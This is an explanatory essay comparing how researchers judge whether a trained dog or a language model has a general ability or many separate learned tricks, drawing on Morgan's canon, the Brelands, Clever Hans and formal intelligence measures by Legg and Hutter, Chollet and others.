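# General intelligence or many learned tricks: how to judge a trained animal and an AI system

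## What the dog example asks

People who train animals and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same problem. When a learner does well on tasks it has practised, they want to know whether it has one ability that would serve for other tasks too, or a collection of separate responses that happen to cover the tasks on show. Comparative psychologists, who study how the minds of different species compare, have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century. Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, met it much more recently and have begun to borrow the psychologists' methods.

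Suppose a dog sits, stays and begs on command. One hypothesis is that it has learned three separate tricks. A trick is a response that training has tied to a particular cue, such as the word "sit", and it works in conditions like those of training. Each trick works without the others. The rival hypothesis is that the dog has one ability that shows itself in three ways. For instance, it might have grasped that people use sounds to request particular acts, and have become good at working out which act goes with which sound. This comparison is an informal aid to thinking, not an experimental result.

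Watching the dog obey the three commands cannot show which hypothesis is right, because the dog would be expected to obey them under either one. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio P(observation | one ability) / P(observation | three tricks). If a well-drilled dog would obey 95 times in 100 under either hypothesis, the ratio for each obedient sit is 1, and a thousand of them leave the odds unchanged.

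The two explanations make different predictions about situations outside the dog's training. The owner could teach a fourth command and count the lessons it takes, give an old command from behind a door, or ask for two acts in an order the dog has never met. There is little reason to expect success in any of these cases if the dog has learned three separate tricks, and more reason if it has a shared ability, though how much more depends on what the ability is. The dog may also have a mix of the two, such as three separate tricks and a general readiness to watch its owner's hands.

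### How a dog learns to sit

Dog trainers rely on operant conditioning, in which a response becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it. A consequence that makes the response more frequent is called reinforcement, and for a dog it is usually food.

A trainer can reinforce a sit only after the dog has sat, so trainers usually start by luring the dog into position. In the Best Friends Animal Society's *How to Teach a Dog to Sit in 3 Easy Steps*, the trainer holds a treat near the dog's nose and moves it slowly up and over the head. As the head goes up, the rear goes down, and when the rear touches the ground the trainer sounds a clicker and gives the dog the treat. If the rear stays up, the trainer rewards the dog for raising its head to follow the treat, and in time the rear should start to drop. Psychologists call this rewarding of partial steps "shaping." A trainer can also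 wait until the dog sits on its own and reward that. The American Kennel Club's *Virtual Home Manners Train Your Dog to Sit on Command* calls this "capturing."

So far the dog is following food. The cue, the feature of the situation that triggers the response, is the treat in front of its nose, and the rest of the training moves the response to a different cue. Maddie's Fund (2019), an American animal-welfare foundation, recommends eight to ten lured sits and then nine or ten more with the same movement of an empty hand. This movement becomes a signal, which the trainer can gradually make smaller. Trainers commonly wait to add the word "sit" until the dog sits reliably. The Humane Society of Huron Valley's *Teaching Sit* requires the dog to sit ten times out of ten, several trials in a row, before the trainer adds the word. The trainer says "sit", waits one full second, and then moves the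 hand. Because the word regularly comes just before a signal that already works, the dog begins to sit on the word alone, and the trainer can drop the signal.

A dog can look fully trained well before that point. If the trainer always holds a treat, the dog may come to depend on it. The American Kennel Club's *How to Fade the Lure* includes a check for this, which is to give the word or the hand signal with no treat. A dog that stays standing has probably learned to sit for food held in front of it rather than in response to the word, even though it sat every time its owner said "sit" in training.

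Two more terms from the study of conditioning matter for the comparison with general ability. Extinction is the decline of a response once reinforcement stops, so a dog that is never again rewarded for sitting will eventually sit less often. Generalisation is the spread of a response to situations that resemble the trained one. It allows a dog to sit for a guest as well as for its owner, but it also produces errors. The Whole Dog Journal's *Dog Training Basics* describes a dog, Luna, that confused a reduced hand signal for "down" with a similar signal for "paw". Since generalisation is part of ordinary conditioning, a dog that learned to sit in the kitchen and then sits in the garden need not have any general ability. The two places may be alike in the respects the dog responds to.

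"Stay" and "beg" both start from a sit. In The Kennel Club's *How do I teach my dog to sit*, the trainer lengthens the sit by withholding the treat for a second or two, then for a few seconds, and later by stepping a pace or two away before returning to reward the dog. In the American Kennel Club's *How to Teach Your Dog to Sit*, begging also begins with a seated dog. The trainer raises a treat until the dog's front paws leave the ground, then has the dog rise a little higher each time before rewarding it. Even a dog that has learned only separate tricks will therefore learn "beg" faster if it already knows "sit", because the two share a posture. Knowing "sit" would not help it learn a command that does not begin from a sit.

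### Tony and the gate

The best-known case of a dog whose trick looked like understanding comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he described how his fox terrier Tony let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan wrote that an observer might well suppose that Tony clearly perceived both his goal and the means to it. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints a fuller version of the passage, in which the observer credits Tony with wondering, in a rough way, why the gate stays shut and working out that the latch is the reason.

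Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall beside the gate, pushing his head out between the iron bars at different places for three or four minutes at a time. He had often gone out through the gate but paid it no special attention. Then he happened to lift the latch by putting his head out under it. He drew back and had begun looking out elsewhere when he noticed the gate swinging open, and he bolted. From then on Morgan waited for the dog to lift the latch instead of opening the gate himself. Tony gradually stopped trying the wrong places, but he needed nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right one.

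Morgan returned to the story in *The Animal Mind*, adding that the habit then stayed constant for the remaining five or six years of the dog's life. He had also used many biscuits to try to teach Tony to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head, but failed. A dog that understood what the latch did might have learned the new method easily, although a firmly fixed movement can be hard to replace whatever the animal understands.

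Morgan also tested Tony on throws he had not practised. He first threw a ball into a corner so that it glanced off the left-hand wall, and by the fourth day Tony habitually cut across to meet it. On the fifth day Morgan threw the ball against the right-hand wall. Tony ran left as before and searched for eleven minutes without finding it, and three repetitions went much the same way. Over the following days he learned the short cut to the right, but then failed again when Morgan threw to the left. If Tony had understood how balls rebound, he could have met the ball off either wall, but he behaved as though he had learned a separate run for each. This was one dog with one observer, but the design is sound because it tests a case where the two hypotheses predict different results.

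Morgan interpreted such cases by a rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. An investigator should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the scale of psychological evolution can fairly account for it. Tony's lucky lift of the latch and the repetitions that followed are enough to explain the trick, without supposing that he understood how latches work. Morgan defended the rule by arguing that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so a given species may not have developed the higher ones yet, and anyone who claims that it has must show good reason. He added that the canon allows an explanation based on a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

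Later writers have often treated the canon as a preference for simple explanations, which invites the objection that simplicity does not show which explanation is true. Morgan himself wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought that crediting an animal with reason was often simpler, and that this was why people did it so readily.

The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has pressed the objection furthest. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, he points out that there are several kinds of simplicity and that they can conflict. If humans and a closely related primate behave alike, one change in a common ancestor is a simpler history than two independent changes, and this can favour the higher explanation for the primate. An explanation by trial and error may also need more assumptions about the animal's past. He argues that when the evidence does not favour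 either explanation, an investigator can remain neutral and need not accept the lower one by default.

Fitzpatrick adds that crediting an animal with too little is an error, just as crediting it with too much is. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes an example of each. Early studies denied that dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, because dogs did badly when an experimenter moved a container holding a reward behind a screen. Later work found that the container itself distracted them, and several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. People made the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse whose apparent arithmetic depended on unconscious cues from his owner.

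The objection does little to weaken Morgan's verdict on Tony, which rested on three weeks of observation and could have stood without any appeal to simplicity. In *Building a science of animal minds*, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich read the canon chiefly as a call to study by experiment how a behaviour develops, though they grant that Morgan did prefer lower explanations and sometimes used the canon to argue for them. On their reading, the canon gives the owner of the dog that sits, stays and begs a reason to look at how the dog learns before claiming it has a general ability, but no evidence that the ability is absent.

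### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). If the network gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one hundredth. The training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text.

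Pretraining produces a network that is good at continuing text, and developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use selected examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe both methods for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers fine-tune these models on curated examples of such reasoning and apply reinforcement learning in formal domains where a program can verify the result.

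Reinforcement learning is the stage of training most like the dog's lessons, because rewarded responses become more frequent. It also shares the lessons' main weakness as evidence. When a reward depends only on the outcome, the learner can earn it by any method that produces that outcome. The dog gets the treat whether it attended to the word, the hand or the food, and the model gets its reward for a correct sum whether it calculated the answer or memorised it. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to distinguish performance, which is how well behaviour meets some standard of success, from competence, which is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A model with a giant table of memorised sums would do as well as a model with a general method of adding on every sum in the table, but only the second could handle a new sum. High marks on trained tasks therefore don't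 show whether a model has a general ability or many learned tricks, just as obedience to three commands doesn't show this for a dog.

A model's failure can also be misleading. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of arithmetic with large numbers, which language models have done poorly. This is partly because common numbers such as 100 reach the model as single units instead of separate digits, which makes sums over long strings awkward. Performance improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem. As with the container that distracted the dogs, a fault in the test conditions looked like the lack of an ability.

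Pretraining has no good counterpart in the dog's education. The network is given the correct next word every time, rather than learning from the consequences of its actions. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarks that this kind of supervised learning is nearly absent in the animal kingdom. Pretraining is also harder to observe. Morgan could watch Tony's trick develop from start to finish in a dozen outings, while a language model's training text is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. An outsider who sees only the finished model has not seen how it learned, just as the passer-by at the gate had not seen how Tony did.

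### What an animal has before training

The comparison fails most seriously on what the learner can do before training begins. Dogs sit without lessons, which is why capturing works. The trainer links an act the dog already performs to a word it did not know. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals commercially in Hot Springs, Arkansas, found out how much such prior behaviour can matter. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species and had met a pattern of failures for which their training in psychology had not prepared them.

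One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It managed with a single coin, though it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and was slow to let go. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. No food followed the rubbing, so extinction should have reduced it, but it got worse. Pigs quickly learned a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for each reward. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins along the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. Making the animals hungrier only strengthened the habit.

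In one of the Brelands' displays, a hen pulled a loop to swing a small bat at a ball, then ran along her cage to eat if the ball reached the back fence. The training failed when the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. Well-trained birds chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, though they had never had access to it before. In another project, the birds only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of them began scratching vigorously at it. The Brelands turned this unplanned behavior into a successful exhibit of a "dancing" chicken, which might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* observes that the acts in the Brelands' shows were seldom new to the animals. Ducks that seemed to play the guitar, for example, were dabbling over the strings as they dabble for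 food.

Breland and Breland named the pattern "instinctive drift". When an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour similar to the trained response, the trained response shifts towards it over time, even when this delays food. They concluded that psychologists had wrongly assumed that an animal arrives in the laboratory as virtually a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be conditioned about equally well to any stimulus. On CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland Bailey recalls that the paper met with a warm reception from biologists and others interested in species differences, but with suspicion among behaviour analysts that the couple had deserted the field. B. F. Skinner, the leading figure in the study of operant conditioning, at first also saw the paper as a desertion.

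The paper is a trainers' report of selected failures, with few figures for how often they occurred, so it cannot establish how common drift is. Its explanation is also open to revision. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was closer to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly precedes food comes to trigger food-related behaviour before the food arrives. On that account, the pig roots at the coin because the coin has become a signal for food. No trainer taught the pig to root, though, and this is enough to refute the view that an animal begins training as a blank slate.

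A language model comes much nearer to one. Its designers choose the form of the network and the learning procedure, but a network with random weights cannot complete a sentence, and nearly everything it later does comes from training. Karpathy's *The space of minds* contrasts the pressure on animals to survive in the jungle with the pressure on language models to solve the problem or get the upvote. In the essay on MarketNews, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a stand-in for the inheritance that saves an animal from starting with nothing. If so, a model starts fine-tuning with a repertoire, somewhat as a puppy starts its first lesson with one. But evolution gave the puppy no practice with the word "sit", while the pretraining text may give the model a lot of practice at the same tasks people later test it on.

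When a dog copes with a strange room or a new handler, it may be relying on eyesight, memory and social habits that it would have had without any training. A language model has no comparable endowment, so if it copes with something unfamiliar, it must be using abilities it gained in training. Those abilities could be general or a collection of separate tricks. Morgan's canon is of little help in deciding which, because Morgan's argument for it depended on the order in which faculties evolved in living species, and a language model is not part of that order.

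## Deciding what would count as general

Anyone judging whether a dog or a language model has a general ability must first decide what "general" means. People use the word in at least four ways, and an animal can qualify under one but not another.

The simplest meaning of generality is breadth, the number and variety of tasks a learner can do, however it came to do them. Some researchers mean skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Psychologists who work with test scores often mean a common factor, a statistical quantity that summarises how strongly those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The word can also refer to a single mechanism, an internal process that the learner uses in many different tasks.

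### Two dogs compared

One dog can have more breadth than another but learn much less efficiently. In an invented example, dog A obeys 50 commands and needs 200 trials to learn a new one, while dog B obeys only 5 commands but needs 5 trials to learn a new one. If each dog gets 1,000 more trials and keeps learning at the same rate, A learns 1,000 / 200 = 5 new commands and B learns 1,000 / 5 = 200.

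| | Dog A | Dog B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth before the extra trials (commands known) | 50 | 5 | A |
| Breadth after the extra trials (commands known) | 55 | 205 | B |
| Efficiency before and after (trials per new command) | 200 | 5 | B |

B overtakes A early. Both dogs know 51 commands after 230 trials, and five trials later B knows one more than A. A is still the better choice for someone who needs its original 50 commands tomorrow, but if the buyer doesn't yet know which commands the job will require, B is better.

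Real dogs would be harder to rank. B's new commands might all begin from a sit, which B already knows, while A might have spent its 200 trials on movements that were new to it. A fair comparison has to account for what each dog could already do and how much the new commands differ from the old ones. These figures also don't bear on the other two meanings, because finding a common factor requires scores from many dogs, and a count of commands or trials doesn't show what process produced it.

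### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known attempt to put generality into a formula comes from two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent learns its goal from rewards, as a dog does in training. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. Their measure is

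Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that generates the next observation and reward. A game of chess could be one environment and a course of lessons in sitting another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
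- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description would have a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description 1/1,048,576. Some such weighting is necessary because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they regard preferring simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits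 the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low. Its expected reward is high in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The basic learner would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

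Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K itself cannot be computed exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description, an investigator would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general procedure can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the original measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. As a workable substitute, Legg and Hutter suggested testing the agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that takes a program's running time into account.

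*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the very high weight given to the simplest problems. An agent can gain as much from one 10-bit environment as from 1,024 environments of 20 bits. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by no more than a constant number of bits, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change which of two agents ranks higher. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalls his earlier proof that, for any environment, some reference machine makes that environment dominate every agent's score. If the environment were chess, Deep Blue would rank near the top. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple reference machines, which they expect would keep the effect small for highly capable agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

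Of the four meanings, this measure is closest to breadth. It adds up an agent's success across environments, regardless of how the agent achieves it. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a high score would count as intelligent even if it worked from a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers. The measure also reflects efficiency, because an agent is not told which environment it is in and loses reward while it finds out. But the formula does not penalize prior knowledge, so an agent that already knew the answers would score at least as well as one that learned them quickly.

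### Chollet's definition

Prior knowledge is central to the definition of intelligence that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any more general, either by building in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

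His simplest example is a program that stores a table of situations and good responses to them. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and gives the same response. With enough stored examples, this very large collection of tricks could master any video game, but the program would never get better at handling anything different.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for four things:

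- Scope is the range of tasks over which the comparison applies, each weighted by how much the judge values skill at it.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives during training that is still new to it.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in training.

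In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the overall score is a weighted average of these contributions over the scope. To put numbers on the terms, Chollet uses the same idea as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and H(S | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces this solution with the help of x. Then

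priors = [H(S) − H(S | learner)] / H(S),

generalisation difficulty = H(S | learner, training solution) / H(S).

Here "learner" means the system before training, and "training solution" means the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases.

For example, suppose the solution takes 100 bits to write down and the learner's starting knowledge supplies 20 of them, so its priors are 0.2. If 30 bits are still missing when the training solution is also available, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3. Taking the skill and the value of the task as 1, a learner that reaches the required skill after experience worth 0.4 contributes 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.5. A slower learner might need to see the same information repeatedly. If that brought its experience to 0.8, it would contribute only 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.3.

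If the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing. An example is asking a dog to sit in the same kitchen where it has been drilled to sit hundreds of times. Chollet also wants the test tasks to be new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise a developer could solve a task and build the answer into the system, and the test would measure the developer's ability to generalise.

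Like Legg and Hutter's score, Chollet's cannot be worked out exactly, because it depends on shortest programs. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) builds on his definition to propose a computable "g-index", and notes that the variables in existing definitions are hard to measure. Chollet advises comparing systems that can learn the same tasks and have similar prior knowledge, by setting one standard of skill and seeing which system reaches it with less experience. He also created ARC, a set of visual puzzles, for this kind of comparison. The two dogs could be compared this way if they had similar breeding and upbringing and their owners agreed on the new commands and on what counts as learning one.

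Chollet does not claim that this is the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, whereas Chollet thinks a measure makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and for AI he chooses tasks that matter to humans. The choice of tasks matters for animals too. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relied on sight could make a quick learner look slow.

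### Common factors and shared mechanisms

A common factor describes a pattern in the scores of a group, so a single dog cannot have one. An investigator would need to give many dogs several tests and see whether those that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. Even a clear pattern would not show that a single process caused it. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. If many people ran, swam, did sit-ups and threw basketballs, he would expect all their results to correlate, and a statistician could summarise the pattern as a general factor of fitness. Yet fitness seems to come from many interdependent factors rather than a single one.

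Conversely, suppose every dog had the same process for linking sounds to acts, and it worked equally well in all of them. That process could not explain why some dogs scored higher than others, so it would produce no common factor, however many tasks depended on it.

Anyone looking for a single mechanism also has to say whether it is a mechanism for learning or for performing. A dog may learn "sit", "stay" and "beg" through one process, operant conditioning, and still end up with three separate tricks. Similarly, one training procedure could leave a language model with either a general method of adding or a table of memorised sums. Chollet's framework distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces to perform a particular task.

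A single mechanism can also apply to many tasks without doing them well. The basic learner that outranks Deep Blue uses the same method in every environment. Nine times in ten it takes the action that has brought the best rewards after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. But it cannot learn to alternate between two actions, even when only alternating is rewarded, because it does not take its previous action into account.

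### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) think that evaluators would do better to drop the idea of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. "Generality" is the assumption that a system should perform well on many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and "realism" that intelligence is a real capacity underlying performance. They keep generality and reject the other two. They define a model's generality as the average of its score f(t), between 0 and 1, over tasks t drawn from a distribution Q, which specifies how likely each task is to come up.

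Two models with the same average score can fail in different places, one on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and m is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define the spread S by S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh and propose 1/S as a direct measure of generality. A model that succeeds up to some level of difficulty and then fails has a smaller spread than one whose successes are scattered over a wide range. But a weaker model can score higher on this index, so it means little without the average score. For example, 1/S is about 1.22 for a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond, but about 0.43 for one that solves everything up to difficulty 4.

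They argue against realism on the grounds that scores on different tasks can rise and fall together simply because the tasks make overlapping demands. They write that intelligence may exist, but that invoking it adds "conceptual weight without operational gains". They also compare language models' scores on ARC with the models' ratings on LMArena, a benchmark based on human preferences, and their results on practical tasks such as answering questions. A model that did better on ARC did not necessarily do better on the others.

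This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. If skill differs from the ability to acquire skill, as Chollet maintains, extra training could make a model good at answering questions without making it a faster learner. But the mismatch does count against ARC by another of Chollet's standards, because he wants a benchmark's designers to show that success on it correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks.

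The strongest reply to Dhar and colleagues is that performance on a list of tasks doesn't show how well a system would do on other tasks. A system that had memorised the answers could get full marks on the list and fail everywhere else. Chollet had already made a similar objection to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Developers can prepare for tasks they know in advance, so a benchmark with more tasks still measures skill at those tasks.

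Dhar and colleagues have a partial answer, because their definition refers to the distribution Q and not to a fixed list. If an evaluator draws tasks at random from Q, the results support an estimate for the tasks left out. Dhar and colleagues argue that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with 100 tasks would have about a tenth of the error of a test with one. Testing the same tasks more thoroughly is a poor substitute for adding new ones, since an owner who tests 50 commands a thousand times each has still sampled only 50 commands. One step of the proof includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, although the final bound leaves it out.

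The estimate applies only to tasks from Q, and only if the developer has not prepared specifically for the tasks in the test. Nobody can draw a sample of tasks from Q for a dog or a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what it will face. The paper illustrates the difficulty with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. The engineer who pursues generality builds a robot that succeeds at all three, but it was optimised for all three, so its success at polo does not show that it could play an unfamiliar sport.

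Measuring efficiency does not completely solve the problem. Dog B's speed with new commands does not guarantee that it would quickly learn to track a scent, which the test may not cover. But if the commands really were new to B, stored responses cannot explain why it learned them so fast.

Knowing the mechanism can also help, since an investigator who finds that a model adds by a general method can expect it to succeed on untested sums. Dhar and colleagues may be right that evaluators can do without the word "intelligence", but they go too far if they mean that facts about how a system produces a performance add nothing to evaluating it.

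Each meaning of "general" therefore calls for a different test, and each test leaves something open.

| Meaning of "general" | Test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Set many varied tasks, and change the cues and conditions to find out what success depends on | How the learner would do on tasks unlike those in the test |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Teach new tasks and count the trials or examples needed to reach a set standard, allowing for prior knowledge | How much the learner can already do, and how fast it would learn outside the chosen scope |
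| Common factor | Give many tests to many animals or AI systems and see whether high scores go together | Whether one process or several overlapping ones cause the pattern |
| Single mechanism | Ask for untrained combinations of skills as indirect evidence, then examine or disrupt the internal process | How well the mechanism works, and how many other tasks it serves |

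## Checking what the performance depends on

When a dog learns to sit in its owner's kitchen, it hears the word "sit" in a particular voice, sees a person standing and looking at it, and may notice a hand moving towards a pocket. Any of these could be the cue. To find out which ones matter, an investigator lists the features present in training, changes one while keeping the others the same, and records whether the dog still sits.

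| Feature present in training | Change | What a dog that depends only on the word should do |
|---|---|---|
| The word "sit" | Say "banana" in the same tone, with the usual gestures | Stay standing |
| The owner's gestures | Say "sit" with hands behind the back | Sit |
| Food | Say "sit" with no food in the room | Sit |
| The sight of the owner | Say "sit" from behind a screen | Sit |
| The kitchen | Say "sit" in a room the dog has never entered | Sit |

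If the dog fails only when its owner is behind the screen, it probably needs to see something about the owner, and the investigator can then hide the face, the hands and the body in turn. Mixing ordinary trials with the altered ones helps, because a dog that keeps sitting in the ordinary trials is not too tired or too full to sit in the others.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught him to read, spell, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes. Hans usually answered by tapping his right forefoot. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests that showed how Hans produced his answers.

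Pfungst first changed what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numerals, sometimes held so that nobody present could see the number. In one series, von Osten asked the questions, and Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten couldn't see, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst then repeated each test with the answer known.

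| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among several placards | All 14 | None of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

This control works only if nobody in sight knows the answer. When Pfungst asked Hans which weekday certain dates fell on, the horse got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was present and knew those four. With more remote dates, the keeper and the horse both failed.

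Hans evidently needed somebody who knew the answer, but it was not yet clear what he got from that person. Von Osten thought the horse could hear his unspoken questions. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when the questioner did not ask the question at all, even silently, so the cue had to come while the horse was tapping. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans got only 2 of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped into view, with the blinders still on, Hans got 89% of 56 answers right, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

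Earlier tests with smaller blinders were less conclusive. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those correctly, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen. By that classification, Hans was right in about 53% of the unseen tests and would seem not to need to see the questioner.

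The cue was a pair of very small movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches tried to confirm that the head moved before the hoof. Their timings were inconsistent for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, and some series showed the opposite order.

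Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he stooped, Hans tapped, even if no one had asked him anything. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20, and 26 tests of this kind gave similar results. Removing a cue can spoil a performance for many reasons, including confusion or fright. It is much harder to explain how Pfungst could get any answer he chose, right or wrong, unless he had found the cue that controlled the tapping.

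Hans answered new questions on several subjects and from several people, which made him seem to have a general ability. But each successful questioner leaned and straightened in much the same way, giving him the same cue with every question. Success on new cases is good evidence of a general ability only if the investigator has removed the old cue.

### What dogs respond to

Dog owners can be wrong about their cues too. In *Factors affecting response of dogs to obedience instruction*, Braem and Mills asked 56 handlers which signals they used to tell their dogs to sit, then filmed them doing it during ordinary training classes. Only 61% gave the spoken command they had described, and only 30% gave the visual one. Most handlers gave some other signal before they spoke, such as a hand movement or a tug on the lead. Thirty-eight dogs sat at the first command, and a dog was more likely to do so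 if it was looking at its handler. Someone watching the class could easily have concluded that all 38 knew the word, though some may have been responding to another signal.

Trainers usually give words and gestures together, and dogs often rely more on the gesture. In *Domestic dogs respond correctly to verbal cues issued by an artificial agent*, Shaw and Riley cite an experiment in which dogs learned a new act with both kinds of signal and the visual one overshadowed the spoken one. In another, dogs that had learned with both responded correctly more often to the visual signal than to the spoken one.

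Still, dogs listen to the sounds in a word. Fukuzawa, Mills and Cooper (2005), in *The effect of human command phonetic characteristics on auditory cognition in dogs*, trained six dogs to sit and to come in response to tape-recorded commands, then changed some of the speech sounds. Altered versions of "sit" in this line of work included "chit" and "sik". Performance fell markedly with every alteration. Because the dogs had learned from recordings, a switch from a live voice to a tape cannot explain the fall.

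In a companion study that year, the three researchers changed the other features of the situation. According to Shaw and Riley's summary, dogs obeyed less well when the command came from a tape recorder, when a screen partly hid the experimenter, and when she turned her back. Braem and Mills list sunglasses, posture and distance as other changes that could reduce obedience. A dog that has learned "sit" from a standing owner who looks it in the face may have learned to respond to that whole scene rather than to the word alone.

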